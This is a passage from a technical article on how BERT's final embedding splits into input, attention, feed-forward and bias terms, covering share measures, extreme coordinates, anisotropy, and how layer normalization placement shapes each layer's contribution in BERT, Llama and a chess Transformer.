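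The distance measure has some odd properties. A term that points in the same direction as the embedding but is twice as long gets 0, because it overshoots by the full length of $e$. Because of the cut-off, an opposing term also gets 0, the same as an absent one. The result also depends on how the terms are grouped. Merging the input and attention terms in the example gives (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5), which is at distance 4 from $e$ and gets 0. The feed-forward term's contribution then rises from 2/3 to 1, though the term itself is unchanged, while its share is 1 under either grouping.

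### A few coordinates can decide the result

Writing $z_r$ for coordinate $r$ of a term, the share is a sum over coordinates:

$$\mu(z) = \sum_{r=1}^{768} \frac{z_r\, e_r}{\|e\|^2}$$

In an embedding where 767 coordinates are 0.5 or −0.5 and the last one is 14, the last coordinate contributes 196 of the squared length of about 388. A term that supplied only this coordinate would have a share of 0.51, and a term that supplied the other 767 would have 0.49. The L1 distance measure would give them 0.04 and 0.96.

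Real models come close to this. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) split the cosine between two embeddings coordinate by coordinate in the same way. They calculated how much each coordinate contributed to the average cosine over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia articles. If all 768 contributed equally, each would account for about 0.13%.

| Model and layer | Average cosine | From the top coordinate | From the second |
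|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.51 | 88% | 0.3% |
| BERT, layer 12 | 0.37 | 69% | 0.5% |
| RoBERTa, layer 11 | 0.70 | 67% | 25% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.75 | 66% | 26% |

These cosines compare different tokens, while a share compares a term with its own embedding. But the figures also imply a minimum for a coordinate's average share of a single embedding's squared length. If each embedding is scaled to length 1, the average product of a coordinate's values in two random embeddings is the square of that coordinate's average value. This can't exceed the coordinate's average square, which is its average share. In BERT's last layer, the average product is 0.69 × 0.37, or about 0.25, so one coordinate out of 768 holds, on average, at least a quarter of the squared length of the final embeddings. In RoBERTa, the top two coordinates together hold at least 69% on average.

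The learned weights of layer normalization are probably part of the cause. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) looked for coordinates where both the gain and the bias of a layer's last normalization are at least three standard deviations from the average, in at least half of the layers. BERT-base has two, 308 and 381 (counting from zero), and up to 95% of tokens had abnormally large values there. In the exact sum, an unusual gain that recurs at the same coordinate compounds in the early terms, which go through the most normalizations. An unusual bias is added directly to the bias term. Mickus and colleagues suspect that the bias term accounts for some of the similarity between BERT's embeddings, because it pushes them all towards the same region.

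One should look for these coordinates in the copy of the model being measured, because Kovaleva and colleagues report that copies of BERT-base from different repositories have their extreme coordinates in different places. *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings* (Luo, Kulmizev and Mao, 2020) reports that the lowest value in 96.6% of BERT-base vectors is at coordinate 557, which is neither of the two above.

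### Checking for extreme coordinates

The simplest check is to compute $e_r^2/\|e\|^2$ for each coordinate, average it over tokens, and see whether a few coordinates stand out. If they do, one can delete them from the embedding and from every term, then recompute the shares. The shortened terms still add up to the shortened embedding, so the new shares also add up to 1. If a term's share changes a lot, the original share depended mostly on those coordinates.

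Deleting one coordinate can change a measurement almost completely. Timkey and van Schijndel compared the cosines of token pairs before and after removing the top coordinate. In BERT's layer 11, the new cosines explained only 5% of the variance in the old ones, and in layer 12 they explained 21%. But removing the coordinate with the highest variance hardly changed the Euclidean distances between embeddings in layer 12, where the new distances explained 99% of the variance in the old ones. A large value that is nearly the same in every token mostly cancels when you subtract one embedding from another, but it still affects the lengths and dot products that the decomposition uses.

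The alternative is to keep all coordinates and put them on the same scale. Timkey and van Schijndel do this by standardizing, which means subtracting each coordinate's average over a corpus and dividing by its standard deviation over the corpus. To keep the sum exact, one has to subtract each term's own average but divide all the terms by the standard deviation of the whole embedding:

$$\hat z_{j,r} = \frac{z_{j,r} - \bar z_{j,r}}{\sigma_r(e)}$$

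Dividing each term by its own standard deviation would give terms that no longer add up to the standardized embedding.

Standardizing also removes anything that is the same for all tokens, so the shares then describe where the differences between tokens come from. The bias term's share would probably fall the most, since its learned vectors are constant apart from scaling. There is some evidence that standardized vectors are better for studying meaning. In Timkey and van Schijndel's tests on four models, standardizing brought cosines closer to human ratings of word similarity in all but the early layers of BERT.

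These checks change only the measurement, whereas removing the same coordinates from the running model can do a lot of damage. When Kovaleva and colleagues set the gain and bias of both coordinates to zero in every layer of BERT-base, the loss on masked words rose from 2.30 to 4.53, compared with 2.31 for two random coordinates. For RoBERTa it rose from 1.99 to 7.85. Doing this in BERT's last layer alone didn't disrupt the model. The extreme coordinates therefore seem to matter for the computation inside BERT, so a share that excludes them should supplement the original share rather than replace it.

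### Averaging over tokens

A measurement of BERT usually covers many thousands of tokens, and there are two ways to average a component's share over them. The mean of the ratios is the average of the shares computed for each token. The ratio of the sums is the sum of the dot products divided by the sum of the squared lengths. Suppose one token has a dot product of 0.8 and a squared length of 1, and another has a dot product of 1.8 and a squared length of 9. The shares are 0.8 and 0.2, so the mean of the ratios is 0.5. The ratio of the sums is 2.6/10, or 0.26, because it weights each token by its squared length, so the longer embedding counts nine times as much.

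Both versions add up to 1 over the terms. The mean of the ratios treats all tokens equally, so it is the natural choice for describing a typical token. The two should be fairly close for BERT's own embeddings, which all have the same length before the last gain and bias. They could differ more in a Pre-LN model if one measures the vectors before the final normalization equalizes their lengths. With standardized terms, the ratio of the sums is the share of the variance between tokens that comes from the term, averaged over the coordinates.

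Mickus and Vázquez average the norm ratio and the cosine over their test sentences. Multiplying these two averages doesn't generally give a term's average share. For example, suppose a term has a norm ratio of 1 and a cosine of 0.1 in one token, and a norm ratio of 0.2 and a cosine of 0.9 in another. Its shares are 0.1 and 0.18, which average 0.14, but multiplying the average norm ratio (0.6) by the average cosine (0.5) gives 0.3.

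An average share near zero is also ambiguous. The term may be negligible in every token, or its share may be strongly positive in some tokens and strongly negative in others. Reporting the spread of the shares, or the average norm ratio next to the average share, distinguishes the two cases.

The special tokens need separate figures. In "my dog is hairy", the classification token and the separator are two of the six tokens, so they make up a third of any average over the sentence. They may also behave differently from words. Luo and colleagues found BERT's extreme coordinate in the learned vector for the first position, which always belongs to the classification token, but not in those for other positions. Timkey and van Schijndel found that the extreme coordinates of the models they tested respond strongly to the first position, to full stops, or to both, so punctuation is worth listing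 separately too.

Masked positions also differ from ordinary words, because their input term contains the mask token's vector and no information about the missing word. Averaging the two together would mix two different tasks. Which token to report also depends on the model's task. Ferrando and colleagues used the classification token's contributions when the model classified whole texts, and the mask token's when it predicted whether a missing verb was singular or plural.

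### Choosing a measure

The share is the best measure of how much each kind of sublayer contributes to BERT's final embedding, because the shares add up to 1 and don't depend on how the modules are grouped. It should be reported with the norm ratio, which reveals long terms that other terms cancel. If a few coordinates hold much of the squared length, the shares should also be recomputed without those coordinates to show whether the ranking of the terms depends on them.

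Standardized shares suit the narrower question of what makes one token's embedding different from another's. To measure how much a module changed the vector passing through it, direction matters less, and one can compare the length of the module's output with that of its input. The cosine is useful mainly for explaining a small share, which can come from a short term or from a long one that is nearly perpendicular to the embedding.

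The distance measure has the best experimental support of these measures for ranking the tokens that feed into an attention block. A vector's share of the summed lengths is easier to compute and never negative, but it can give two vectors equal importance even when they cancel each other out.

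## Which kind of sublayer dominates BERT's output

In BERT-base, the feed-forward modules contribute the most to the final embedding, with an average share above 0.4. Mickus and colleagues measured this in 2022 on the uncased model, which converts all text to lower case. They used 10,000 random sentences (almost 900,000 word pieces) from the English part of Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings. They computed the shares of the four terms in the embedding after every layer, including the last. A share at layer 5, for example, compares a term with BERT's vector at that layer, so later modules don't affect it.

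### The shares layer by layer

The measurement starts at layer 0, the extra normalization before the first layer. No module has run yet, so there are only an input term and a bias term, and the input term is much larger. Its share then drops quickly and reaches 0.045 at layer 12.

The feed-forward term has a share of 0.4 or above in most layers. The attention term never averages above 0.3 and is only slightly larger than the bias term. At layer 11 the bias term is the largest of the four and makes up as much as 23% of the final embedding.

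Because the shares add up to 1, these figures also limit the shares that Mickus and colleagues don't state in their text. At layer 12, the input, attention and bias terms together make up at most 0.045 + 0.3 + 0.23 = 0.575, which leaves at least 0.425 for the feed-forward term. At layer 11, if the input share has already fallen to 0.1 or less, the feed-forward and bias terms together make up at least 0.6, and the bias term, the larger of the two, makes up at least 0.3.

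| Stage | Input | Attention | Feed-forward | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | largest | none | none | the rest |
| Layers 1 to 10 | falling quickly | at most 0.3 | mostly 0.4 or above | usually just below attention |
| Layer 11 | small | at most 0.3 | below the bias term | largest, probably 0.3 or more |
| Layer 12 | 0.045 | at most 0.3 | at least 0.425 | up to 0.23 |

The bias term's peak at layer 11 may depend heavily on a single coordinate. Timkey and van Schijndel's figures imply that one coordinate holds, on average, at least about 0.45 of an embedding's squared length at that layer. If the learned biases are large at that coordinate, it could account for most of the peak. Mickus and colleagues did not recompute the shares without extreme coordinates, so this is a guess.

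An input share of 0.045 means that the original vector carried along by the residual connections has nearly disappeared. The output can still contain information about the input word, because a head that attends to its own position adds a transformed copy of the vector there, and the decomposition counts this copy as attention. Mickus and colleagues suggest that the decline of the original vector explains why the lower layers of Transformers do better on tasks about words in isolation. This explanation fits the curve, but they did not test it separately.

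They also argue that if attention accounts for only 30% of an embedding, one can't explain what a Transformer does by studying attention alone. This is right, but the 30% share understates the role of attention. A feed-forward module works on one position at a time, so anything in its output that depends on the neighbouring words came through an attention module first. If a feed-forward module adds a vector specific to riverbanks at the word "bank", it can do so only because attention brought in "river", yet the whole vector counts toward the feed-forward module's share.

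### How much the extra normalization explains

Mickus and colleagues attribute part of the gap between the feed-forward and attention modules to normalization. The feed-forward module comes last in each layer, so its output goes through fewer normalizations than the attention output, which probably affects its size.

In each layer, the attention output goes through one more normalization than the feed-forward output on its way to the final embedding. The counts for layer $l$ are $26 - 2l$ for attention and $25 - 2l$ for feed-forward, which average 13 and 12 over the 12 layers. The extra normalization, the first in the layer, multiplies the attention output by $G_{2l-1}$, the gain divided by the standard deviation. This shrinks the attention output only if $G_{2l-1}$ is below 1.

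For a rough estimate of this factor, suppose the gains are uniform and the token's vector has the same length before and after the attention sublayer. After the attention output $S$ is added to the vector $x$, normalization scales the sum back to the length of $x$, so the factor is $\|x\| / \|x + S\|$. If $S$ is at right angles to $x$ and half as long, this is $1/\sqrt{1.25}$, or about 0.89.

Dividing the attention share by the factor and comparing the result with the feed-forward share again shows how much of the gap this explains. With a bias share of 0.23 at layer 12, the feed-forward share would be 0.425 if the attention share is 0.30, and 0.475 if it is 0.25.

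| Length of attention output relative to its input | Extra factor | Gap explained if attention share is 0.30 | Gap explained if attention share is 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 0.97 | 7% | 3% |
| One half | 0.89 | 28% | 13% |
| Equal | 0.71 | 99% | 46% |

The extra normalization could therefore explain the whole gap only if attention outputs were about as long as the vectors they are added to and the attention share were near its maximum of 0.3. Otherwise, most of the gap must have another cause. The feed-forward modules may output longer vectors, or vectors that point more in the direction of the final embedding. The percentages are only a guide, because the calculation ignores uneven gains and the change in the embedding's direction that a longer attention term would cause. A proper test would divide each attention output's contribution by the recorded $G_{2l-1}$ and compare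 the terms again.

The number of normalizations a term passes through also doesn't predict how the terms rank by size. A normalization's learned bias passes through one fewer normalization than the module output in the same sublayer, but the bias term is smaller than the feed-forward term in most layers.

### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning means training a released model further on a narrower task. Mickus and colleagues repeated the measurement on two fine-tuned versions of the same BERT model, using the same Europarl sentences. One was trained on CoNLL 2003 to mark the names of people, places and organizations. The other was trained on SQuAD v2 to find the answer to a question in a passage or recognize that the passage doesn't contain one.

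In both versions, the input and bias terms have much smaller shares than in the original model, so the attention and feed-forward terms together have a larger share. The feed-forward term still seems to dominate the final embedding. The bias share may be smaller because the learned biases shrank, but it would also fall if the modules' outputs grew in the direction of the embedding.

Mickus and colleagues also used Spearman's rank correlation to check whether the same tokens had high shares before and after fine-tuning. The correlation was lowest for the attention term, meaning that its ranking of tokens changed the most, although the input and bias terms show the clearest drop in their averages. This is possible because the ranking can change even if the average share stays the same.

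The lower layers of the fine-tuned models correlated more strongly with the original model than the upper layers. In the name-tagging model, the changes were mostly in layer 8 and above. The question-answering model also had a large change in the attention term at layer 1, and Mickus and colleagues conclude that SQuAD requires more drastic adaptation than CoNLL 2003. The two fine-tuned models didn't correlate highly with each other, which Mickus and colleagues interpret as a sign that the changes are specific to the task.

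The evidence for these last two conclusions is weak. With only one model per task, effects of the task can't be separated from effects of the random seed or the training settings. The test text also differs from what the question-answering model was trained on, because Europarl sentences don't come with questions. The drop in the input and bias shares is more convincing because it occurred in both models.

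### Why the bias term needs at most 50 dimensions

The bias term differs from token to token, but only in how much it contains of each of 50 fixed vectors. Each normalization's learned bias can be paired with the next module's output bias, because both carry the same scaling. Multiplying their sum by the later gains gives a vector that depends only on BERT's weights:

$$p_\lambda = (g_{\lambda+1} \odot \dots \odot g_{24}) \odot \left(b^{\mathrm{LN}}_\lambda + b^{\mathrm{mod}}_{\lambda+1}\right)$$

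Here $b^{\mathrm{mod}}_{\lambda+1}$ is the bias $b^{\mathrm{att}}$ or $b^{\mathrm{FF}}$ of the module in sublayer $\lambda+1$. It is zero for $\lambda = 24$, where no module follows. The mean shift of normalization $\lambda$ is a multiple of another fixed vector, the product of the gains from that normalization on:

$$q_\lambda = g_\lambda \odot \dots \odot g_{24}$$

The whole bias term is then

$$c = \sum_{\lambda=0}^{24} \frac{1}{s_{\lambda+1} \cdots s_{24}}\; p_\lambda \;-\; \sum_{\lambda=0}^{24} \frac{m_\lambda}{s_\lambda \cdots s_{24}}\; q_\lambda$$

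Only the fractions depend on the text. There are 25 vectors $p_\lambda$ and 25 vectors $q_\lambda$, so the bias terms of all tokens in all texts lie in a space of at most 50 dimensions, or 6.5% of the embedding's 768. The space has fewer dimensions if some of these vectors are linear combinations of others.

Subtracting each term's own mean, instead of collecting the mean shifts in the bias term, removes the vectors $q_\lambda$ and lowers the bound to 25.

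Mickus and colleagues combine the two results and write that a 50-dimensional vector can express 23% of BERT's output. This holds for the bias term's share, but the other terms also extend into those 50 dimensions, so projecting a finished embedding onto them doesn't recover the bias term.

### Does the bias term cause anisotropy?

A set of embeddings is anisotropic if its vectors are concentrated in one region of the space instead of pointing evenly in all directions. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) describes this region as a cone that narrows as anisotropy increases. A common measure is the average cosine between random tokens' embeddings, which is near 0 if the directions are evenly spread.

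The formula for the bias term supports Mickus and colleagues' suspicion that it is partly responsible for BERT's anisotropy. Standard deviations are positive, so each $p_\lambda$ enters every token's embedding with a positive coefficient. The learned biases can push harder on some tokens than on others, but never in the opposite direction. (The mean shifts can have either sign.)

The bias term peaks at layer 11 and then falls, and anisotropy is also lower at layer 12 than at layer 11. Ethayarajh found that BERT's second-to-last layer is much more anisotropic than its last, and Timkey and van Schijndel reported average cosines of 0.51 at layer 11 and 0.37 at layer 12. This is only two layers of one model, but it is the pattern one would expect if the bias term contributed to anisotropy.

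One can also estimate how much of the average cosine the bias term could supply. Scale each embedding to length 1 and its terms by the same factor, and write a bar for the average over tokens. The average cosine between random pairs is then the squared length of the average embedding, which splits exactly into four parts:

$$\|\bar e\|^2 = \bar i \cdot \bar e + \bar h \cdot \bar e + \bar f \cdot \bar e + \bar c \cdot \bar e$$

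If the scaled bias term were identical for all tokens, its part, $\bar c \cdot \bar e$, would equal its average share. This would be up to 0.23 out of 0.37 at layer 12, or about 60%, and a share of 0.3 at layer 11 would also be about 60% of 0.51. The real figures could be quite different, because the bias term varies and the cosines come from Wikipedia articles instead of Europarl. Mickus and colleagues did not compute this split, though calculating it requires only the averages of the four terms.

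Later work makes the mechanism more plausible. *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance* (2024) splits the average squared length of a set of embeddings into the squared length of their mean and their variance around it. It argues that layer normalization keeps the squared lengths fairly uniform in BERT and RoBERTa, and finds a strong trade-off between the length of the mean and the variance among the embeddings of individual words. If the total is nearly fixed, a shared vector that lengthens the mean reduces the variance between tokens.

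But anisotropy also appears without BERT's biases. Ethayarajh found it in every layer except the input layer of ELMo, an older model that uses recurrent networks instead of Transformer layers, and cited evidence of it in skip-gram vectors, which assign one fixed vector to each word. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) reviews earlier work in which trained word vectors shared a dominant mean direction that reflected word frequency more than meaning. It also compares six recent language models and finds about 60 times as much anisotropy in GPT-OSS-120B as in the next-highest model, so the effect varies widely even among Transformers.

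Other causes are possible. *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?* (2023) suggests that the training data may distort the embedding space, for example because word frequencies are very uneven. *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers* (2024) explains theoretically how attention without feed-forward modules can align the vectors of all tokens. In BERT, such an effect would appear in the average attention term and might add to the effect of the biases.

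The bias term is therefore probably one cause of anisotropy in BERT, and possibly a large one in the last two layers, but it can't be the general explanation. The fine-tuned models allow a further test because their bias shares are much smaller. If the bias term matters as much as estimated, their embeddings should be less anisotropic than the original model's, unless the other terms compensate.

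Anisotropy from a shared offset may also do little harm. *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers* (2021) questions whether methods for removing anisotropy from Transformers are useful, and cites evidence that the embeddings are locally isotropic, meaning they spread out evenly within smaller regions. Adding the same vector to every embedding doesn't change the distances between them, so a nearly constant bias term would be compatible with local isotropy.

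### Other encoders

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published the four shares for BERT-large or any other pretrained encoder. The closest follow-up is Mickus and Vázquez's work on translation decoders, but they tried the share only in preliminary experiments and left it out of the paper for simplicity.

Other researchers use the same kind of sum for different purposes. *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition* (2024) writes the output of vision Transformers as a sum over heads and feed-forward modules. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) does this for decoder-only language models, where projecting each module's output onto the vocabulary shows which words it makes more likely. *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance* (Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues, 2026) compares 25 embedding models by how well the neighbourhoods of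 paired texts match, but does not split the embeddings by module.

RoBERTa would be a useful model to try next. It has the same architecture as BERT, so the number of normalizations could not explain a difference between the two models' shares. One would have to report RoBERTa's shares with and without its two most extreme coordinates.

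## Which layers dominate, and how normalization decides it

Normalization favors BERT's later layers over its earlier ones, and the later layers may well supply most of the final embedding. The four published shares don't show this directly, because each covers all 12 layers. But the input share of 0.045 is for a single vector that passes through the whole network, and under a few assumptions we can use it to estimate every layer's contribution.

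### How an old term loses its share

If all gains are equal, normalization alone doesn't change the shares, because it divides every term by the same standard deviation. A term loses share when a later module adds a new term to the sum. Normalization then scales the enlarged sum back to a standard length, which shrinks the old term too.

The two designs differ in how large a module's output is compared with the vector it is added to. In both, normalization gives each module an input of roughly standard length, so the length of its output doesn't depend on how long the running sum has become. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) makes a similar point about Pre-LN language models, where the next block's computation depends far more on the direction of the running sum than on its scale. BERT adds the output to a vector of standard length at every depth, while a Pre-LN model adds it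 to a sum that keeps growing.

Suppose the starting vector and every module's output have length 1, and each output is at right angles to everything before it. In a Post-LN model, the starting vector makes up half of the sum after one module, a quarter after two and an eighth after three. In a Pre-LN model, the shares are a half, a third and a quarter. After 24 modules, the starting vector's share is about 1 in 17 million under Post-LN and 1 in 25 under Pre-LN.

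The exact sum is also simpler for a Pre-LN model. With $G$, $m$ and $b$ taken from the final normalization and $S_j$ for the output of module $j$, a model with 24 modules computes

$$e = G \odot \Big(x_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{24} S_j\Big) - mG + b$$

Every module's output carries the same factor $G$, so a module's place in the stack has no direct effect on its share.

### An estimate for BERT

BERT's modules clearly don't double the squared length of the sum each time, since the input share would then be far below 0.045. To find out how much they add, suppose that each sublayer adds a vector at right angles to everything already in the sum, and $r$ times as long as the vector that enters the sublayer. The squared lengths of perpendicular vectors add up, so the total squared length grows by a factor of $1 + r^2$. Each old share falls to a fraction $q = 1/(1+r^2)$ of its previous value. If the input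 share starts at 1, then after 24 sublayers

$$q^{24} = 0.045, \qquad q = 0.045^{1/24} \approx 0.88, \qquad r \approx 0.37$$

Each sublayer then keeps 88% of every old share and contributes 12% of the total. A layer has two sublayers, so it keeps 77% of every old share, and the last layer contributes 23% of the final embedding. The last four layers together contribute $1 - q^8$, or 64%. An old term loses half its share about every five sublayers.

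This result depends on the stated assumptions, the weakest of which is that modules have the same relative size at every depth. If the starting vector and the 24 module outputs were all equally large in the final embedding, the input share would be 1/25, or 0.04, which is almost the measured value. A Pre-LN model with outputs of equal length would give this share, but a Post-LN model could too if its modules' relative sizes fell with depth at the right rate.

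| Part of the final embedding | Fixed relative size | Equal parts |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 4.5% | 4% |
| First layer | 1.3% | 8% |
| First six layers | 17% | 48% |
| Last six layers | 79% | 48% |
| Last four layers | 64% | 32% |
| Last layer | 23% | 8% |

We therefore can't tell from the final input share whether the late layers dominate, but we can from the share after six layers, which would be 21% with a fixed relative size and 8% with equal parts. Mickus and colleagues describe the input share as falling quickly, which if anything suggests a faster early decline than in the first column. The direct approach is to split the attention, feed-forward and bias terms by layer and compute each layer's share, which needs only the forward passes already required for the four shares.

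### What gains, biases and correlated outputs change

Learned gains differ across coordinates, so a term concentrated in coordinates with high gains keeps more than the average share at each normalization.

The calculation counts each normalization's learned bias as part of what the sublayer adds, so the 23% for the last layer would include its normalization biases as well as the outputs of its two modules. The calculation also starts from an input share of 1 at layer 0, although the actual share is lower. Starting from 0.8 lowers the last layer's figure only slightly, from 23% to 21%.

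The assumption of right angles matters more for estimating the size of the outputs. Let $\cos$ be the cosine between a module's output and the running sum, and suppose that the sideways part of the output is at right angles to every old term. Each old share is then multiplied by

$$\frac{1 + r\cos}{1 + 2r\cos + r^2}$$

With $r = 0.37$, this factor is 0.88 for a cosine of 0, about 0.82 for a cosine of 0.3, and about 0.97 for a cosine of −0.3. Over 24 sublayers, the input's share would fall below 1% with a cosine of 0.3 but only to almost half with a cosine of −0.3. A module whose output partly opposes the sum reduces the earlier terms' shares much less because it shortens the sum in their direction.

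We therefore can't infer the size of the modules' outputs from the input share unless we also know their cosines. The figures of 23% and 64% are less sensitive because they hold for any combination of size and cosine that makes each layer keep the same 77%.

The estimate disagrees with the measured shares in one respect. If every sublayer's output were equally large, the attention share would be 88% of the feed-forward share, because each attention output goes through one more sublayer. In BERT's final embedding, the attention share is at most 0.3 and the feed-forward share is at least 0.425, so the ratio is at most 71%. The feed-forward modules must therefore add more than the attention modules do. The figures for whole layers don't change, because they don't depend on how the two modules divide a layer's contribution.

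### How much a sublayer depends on its own module

Translation models provide some evidence about whether relative sizes stay fixed with depth. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Difficulty of Training Transformers*, scaled each module's output to variance 1 and wrote the similarly scaled vector after sublayer $i$ as a weighted sum:

$$\hat x_i = \sum_{j \le i} \beta_{i,j}\, \hat a_j$$

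Here $\hat a_j$ is the scaled output of module $j$, and the weight $\beta_{i,j}$ combines the effects of all the normalizations between that module and sublayer $i$. If the module outputs are uncorrelated, the squared weights add up to 1, and each is a module's share of the variance of sublayer $i$'s output. $\beta_{i,i}^2$ then measures how much sublayer $i$'s output depends on its own module. If all modules have the same output variance, $\beta_{i,i}^2$ is $1/i$ in a Pre-LN model but the same constant at every depth in a Post-LN model.

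Liu and colleagues calculated the weights for 6-layer English-to-German Pre-LN and Post-LN models. Before training, each Pre-LN sublayer depended about equally on all modules up to that point, as the formula predicts. Training made the sublayers depend more on their own modules, but still less than in the Post-LN model, where sublayers depended heavily on their own modules throughout training. This supports the idea that later modules keep a large relative size in a Post-LN model, though these models were half as deep as BERT-base and learned a different task.

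Xiong and colleagues derived the expected squared length of the vectors before training. For vectors of $d$ numbers, it is $\frac{3}{2}d$ just before a Post-LN layer's last normalization, at every depth. In a Pre-LN model, it lies between $(1 + \frac{l}{2})d$ and $(1 + \frac{3l}{2})d$ after $l$ layers. After 12 layers this is between $7d$ and $19d$, so the vector is 2.6 to 4.4 times as long as it was at the start.

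The Post-LN figure implies that the earlier terms keep two thirds of the total squared length after each feed-forward sublayer, because the vector enters with squared length $d$ and the module adds $\frac{1}{2}d$. After twelve such steps, the input's share would be less than 1%, even if attention added nothing. The derivation assumes a single head, uniform attention and square weight matrices, so it doesn't describe BERT's initialization. In that simplified setting, random modules would reduce the input's share faster than BERT's trained modules do.

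How strongly a sublayer's output depends on its own module also affects training. Liu and colleagues show that a small random change to the weights alters the model's output by an amount proportional to the sum of all $\beta_{i,i}^2$. This sum grows in proportion to the number of layers in a Post-LN model, but only with the logarithm of that number in a Pre-LN model. They consider this amplification the main reason Post-LN models are hard to train. An 18-layer model with a Post-LN encoder still diverged after they removed its vanishing gradients by replacing its decoder with a Pre-LN one, so vanishing gradients, another common explanation, did not account for the difficulty.

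Weak dependence also has a drawback. In a search over 15 training settings, the Post-LN model diverged in 7, but it beat the Pre-LN model in 7 of the other 8. Liu and colleagues then built a Post-LN model that starts with a dependence of about $1/i$ and can increase it during training. With 18 layers each in the encoder and decoder, it reached a BLEU score of 29.03, compared with 28.38 for Pre-LN. An ordinary Post-LN model of that depth failed to train.

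Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ResiDual*, describe the same weakness of Pre-LN from the perspective of a single module. Assuming independent outputs of equal size, they calculate how much module $k$ changes the normalized sum. The variance of the change in each coordinate is

$$\omega_k^2 = \frac{2}{\sqrt{k}\,(\sqrt{k-1} + \sqrt{k})}$$

which is about 0.59 for the second module and 0.04 for the 24th. The vectors in the upper layers of a deep Pre-LN model would therefore be very similar to one another.

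### How trained Pre-LN models compensate

The modules of a trained Pre-LN model can produce outputs of different lengths. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) points out that the sum of $L$ independent contributions of length 1 has an expected squared length of $L$. The next module would need an output of length about $\sqrt{L}$ to overwrite that sum. According to the paper, later modules do produce longer outputs, probably because the gains in their input normalizations are larger.

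If the outputs grow fast enough, a Pre-LN model can have the same geometric decay as a Post-LN one. For earlier components to keep 88% of their shares after each sublayer, the sum would have to become about 7% longer with each sublayer, or about 14% longer per layer. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) cites work by Heimersheim and Turner that found such exponential growth. Training can therefore partly counteract the effect of where the normalization is placed.

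Pre-LN also treats tokens in the same layer unequally. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) notes that the same module output barely affects a long running sum but can substantially change the direction of a short one. The module can't adjust for this, because its input has been normalized and no longer carries information about the sum's length. The problem is much smaller in BERT, where the running sums of all tokens have the same length before LayerNorm applies its gains and biases.

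### Contributions by depth in Llama 3.1 70B

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured how contributions vary with depth in Llama 3.1 70B, a large Pre-LN decoder (a model that generates text one token at a time). They ran it on 10 maths word problems and compared the length of each module's output with the length of the running sum it is added to.

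The sum grew rapidly with depth. In the first half of the network, the modules' outputs grew at about the same rate, so their relative size was fairly steady. Around the middle, their relative size dropped sharply, more so for attention than for the feed-forward modules, and it rose again only in the last few layers. The first half of Llama is therefore closer to the estimate for BERT, in which the relative size is fixed. The drop in the middle would be expected if the outputs stopped growing as fast as the sum. Csordás and colleagues suggest that weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, discourages later layers from fully compensating for the sum's growth.

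The cosines between the outputs and the running sum change at the same depth. They are near zero in the first layer, mostly positive in the next few, and mostly negative for the rest of the first half. In the second half they are positive. Csordás and colleagues interpret negative cosines as a sign that a module is erasing features, and positive ones as a sign that it is strengthening existing ones. By the formula above, a module with a negative cosine also displaces less of the old sum than its length suggests, so relative size alone overstates how much the first half of Llama replaces.

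To see whether later layers depend on earlier ones, Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer at a time and recorded how much each later layer's contribution changed. They took the largest relative change over all tokens and prompts, so that a dependence that mattered for only a few tokens would still show up. Skipping a layer in the first half changed the later contributions considerably, while skipping one in the second half changed them much less. Skipping a second-half layer only for earlier tokens had almost no effect on the computation for later tokens, apart from a few layers at the very top.

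The layers in the second half matter about as much as the earlier ones for predicting the next token. Their outputs are relatively small, but they refine the prediction for the current position. Csordás and colleagues also applied the model's output layer to the running sum at each depth to get a prediction, a method called the logit lens. These predictions began to approach the final one at about the depth where the relative sizes of the layers' outputs drop.

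These results aren't directly comparable with BERT's shares because a relative size, unlike a share, ignores direction and compares an output with the sum at that depth. Llama also differs from BERT in size, task and training data, so normalization isn't the only possible reason for a different pattern. Still, the drop in the middle shows that relative size can't be assumed constant in a trained model without measuring it.

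### A Post-LN chess network

Some Post-LN models change the balance between old and new terms explicitly. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied the decomposition of Mickus and colleagues to one of these, the encoder of the chess program Leela Chess Zero. It has 15 layers and 768 numbers per token, and its tokens are the 64 squares of the board. Each sublayer computes

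$$\mathrm{LN}(\alpha x + S(x)), \qquad \alpha = (2 \cdot 15)^{1/4} \approx 2.34$$

DeepNorm, a method for stabilizing the training of deep Post-LN models, lengthens the old sum $x$ by a factor of $\alpha$ before adding the module's output. If that output is as long as $x$ and at right angles to it, the old terms keep $\alpha^2/(\alpha^2+1)$ of the total, or 85%, compared with 50% without $\alpha$.

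In the exact sum, every later sublayer multiplies a term by $\alpha$ in addition to the usual factor $G$. The starting vector gains a factor of $\alpha^{30}$, the attention output of layer $l$ gains $\alpha^{31-2l}$, and the feed-forward output gains $\alpha^{30-2l}$. The standard deviations also grow with $\alpha$ and cancel most of the increase from these large powers.

Sandmann and colleagues used this sum to adapt the logit lens to Post-LN, and did not measure shares. In the sum, every early term is multiplied by all the later gains, so an intermediate vector must be too before it reaches the output layer. They therefore set the outputs and biases of all later layers to zero, kept the gains, and recomputed the means and standard deviations. Keeping the normalizations' learned biases changed the proportion of chess puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer.

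The predictions improved most in the last layers. In a tournament between predictions from different layers, the Elo rating (a measure of playing strength) rose only from 993 after the sixth layer to 1,082 after the eleventh, then reached 1,670 after the fourteenth and 2,268 after the fifteenth. Many puzzles also had a correct solution at an intermediate layer but not in the final output. In 63.4% of these cases, the solution was still present after the last attention sublayer, so the last feed-forward module removed it.

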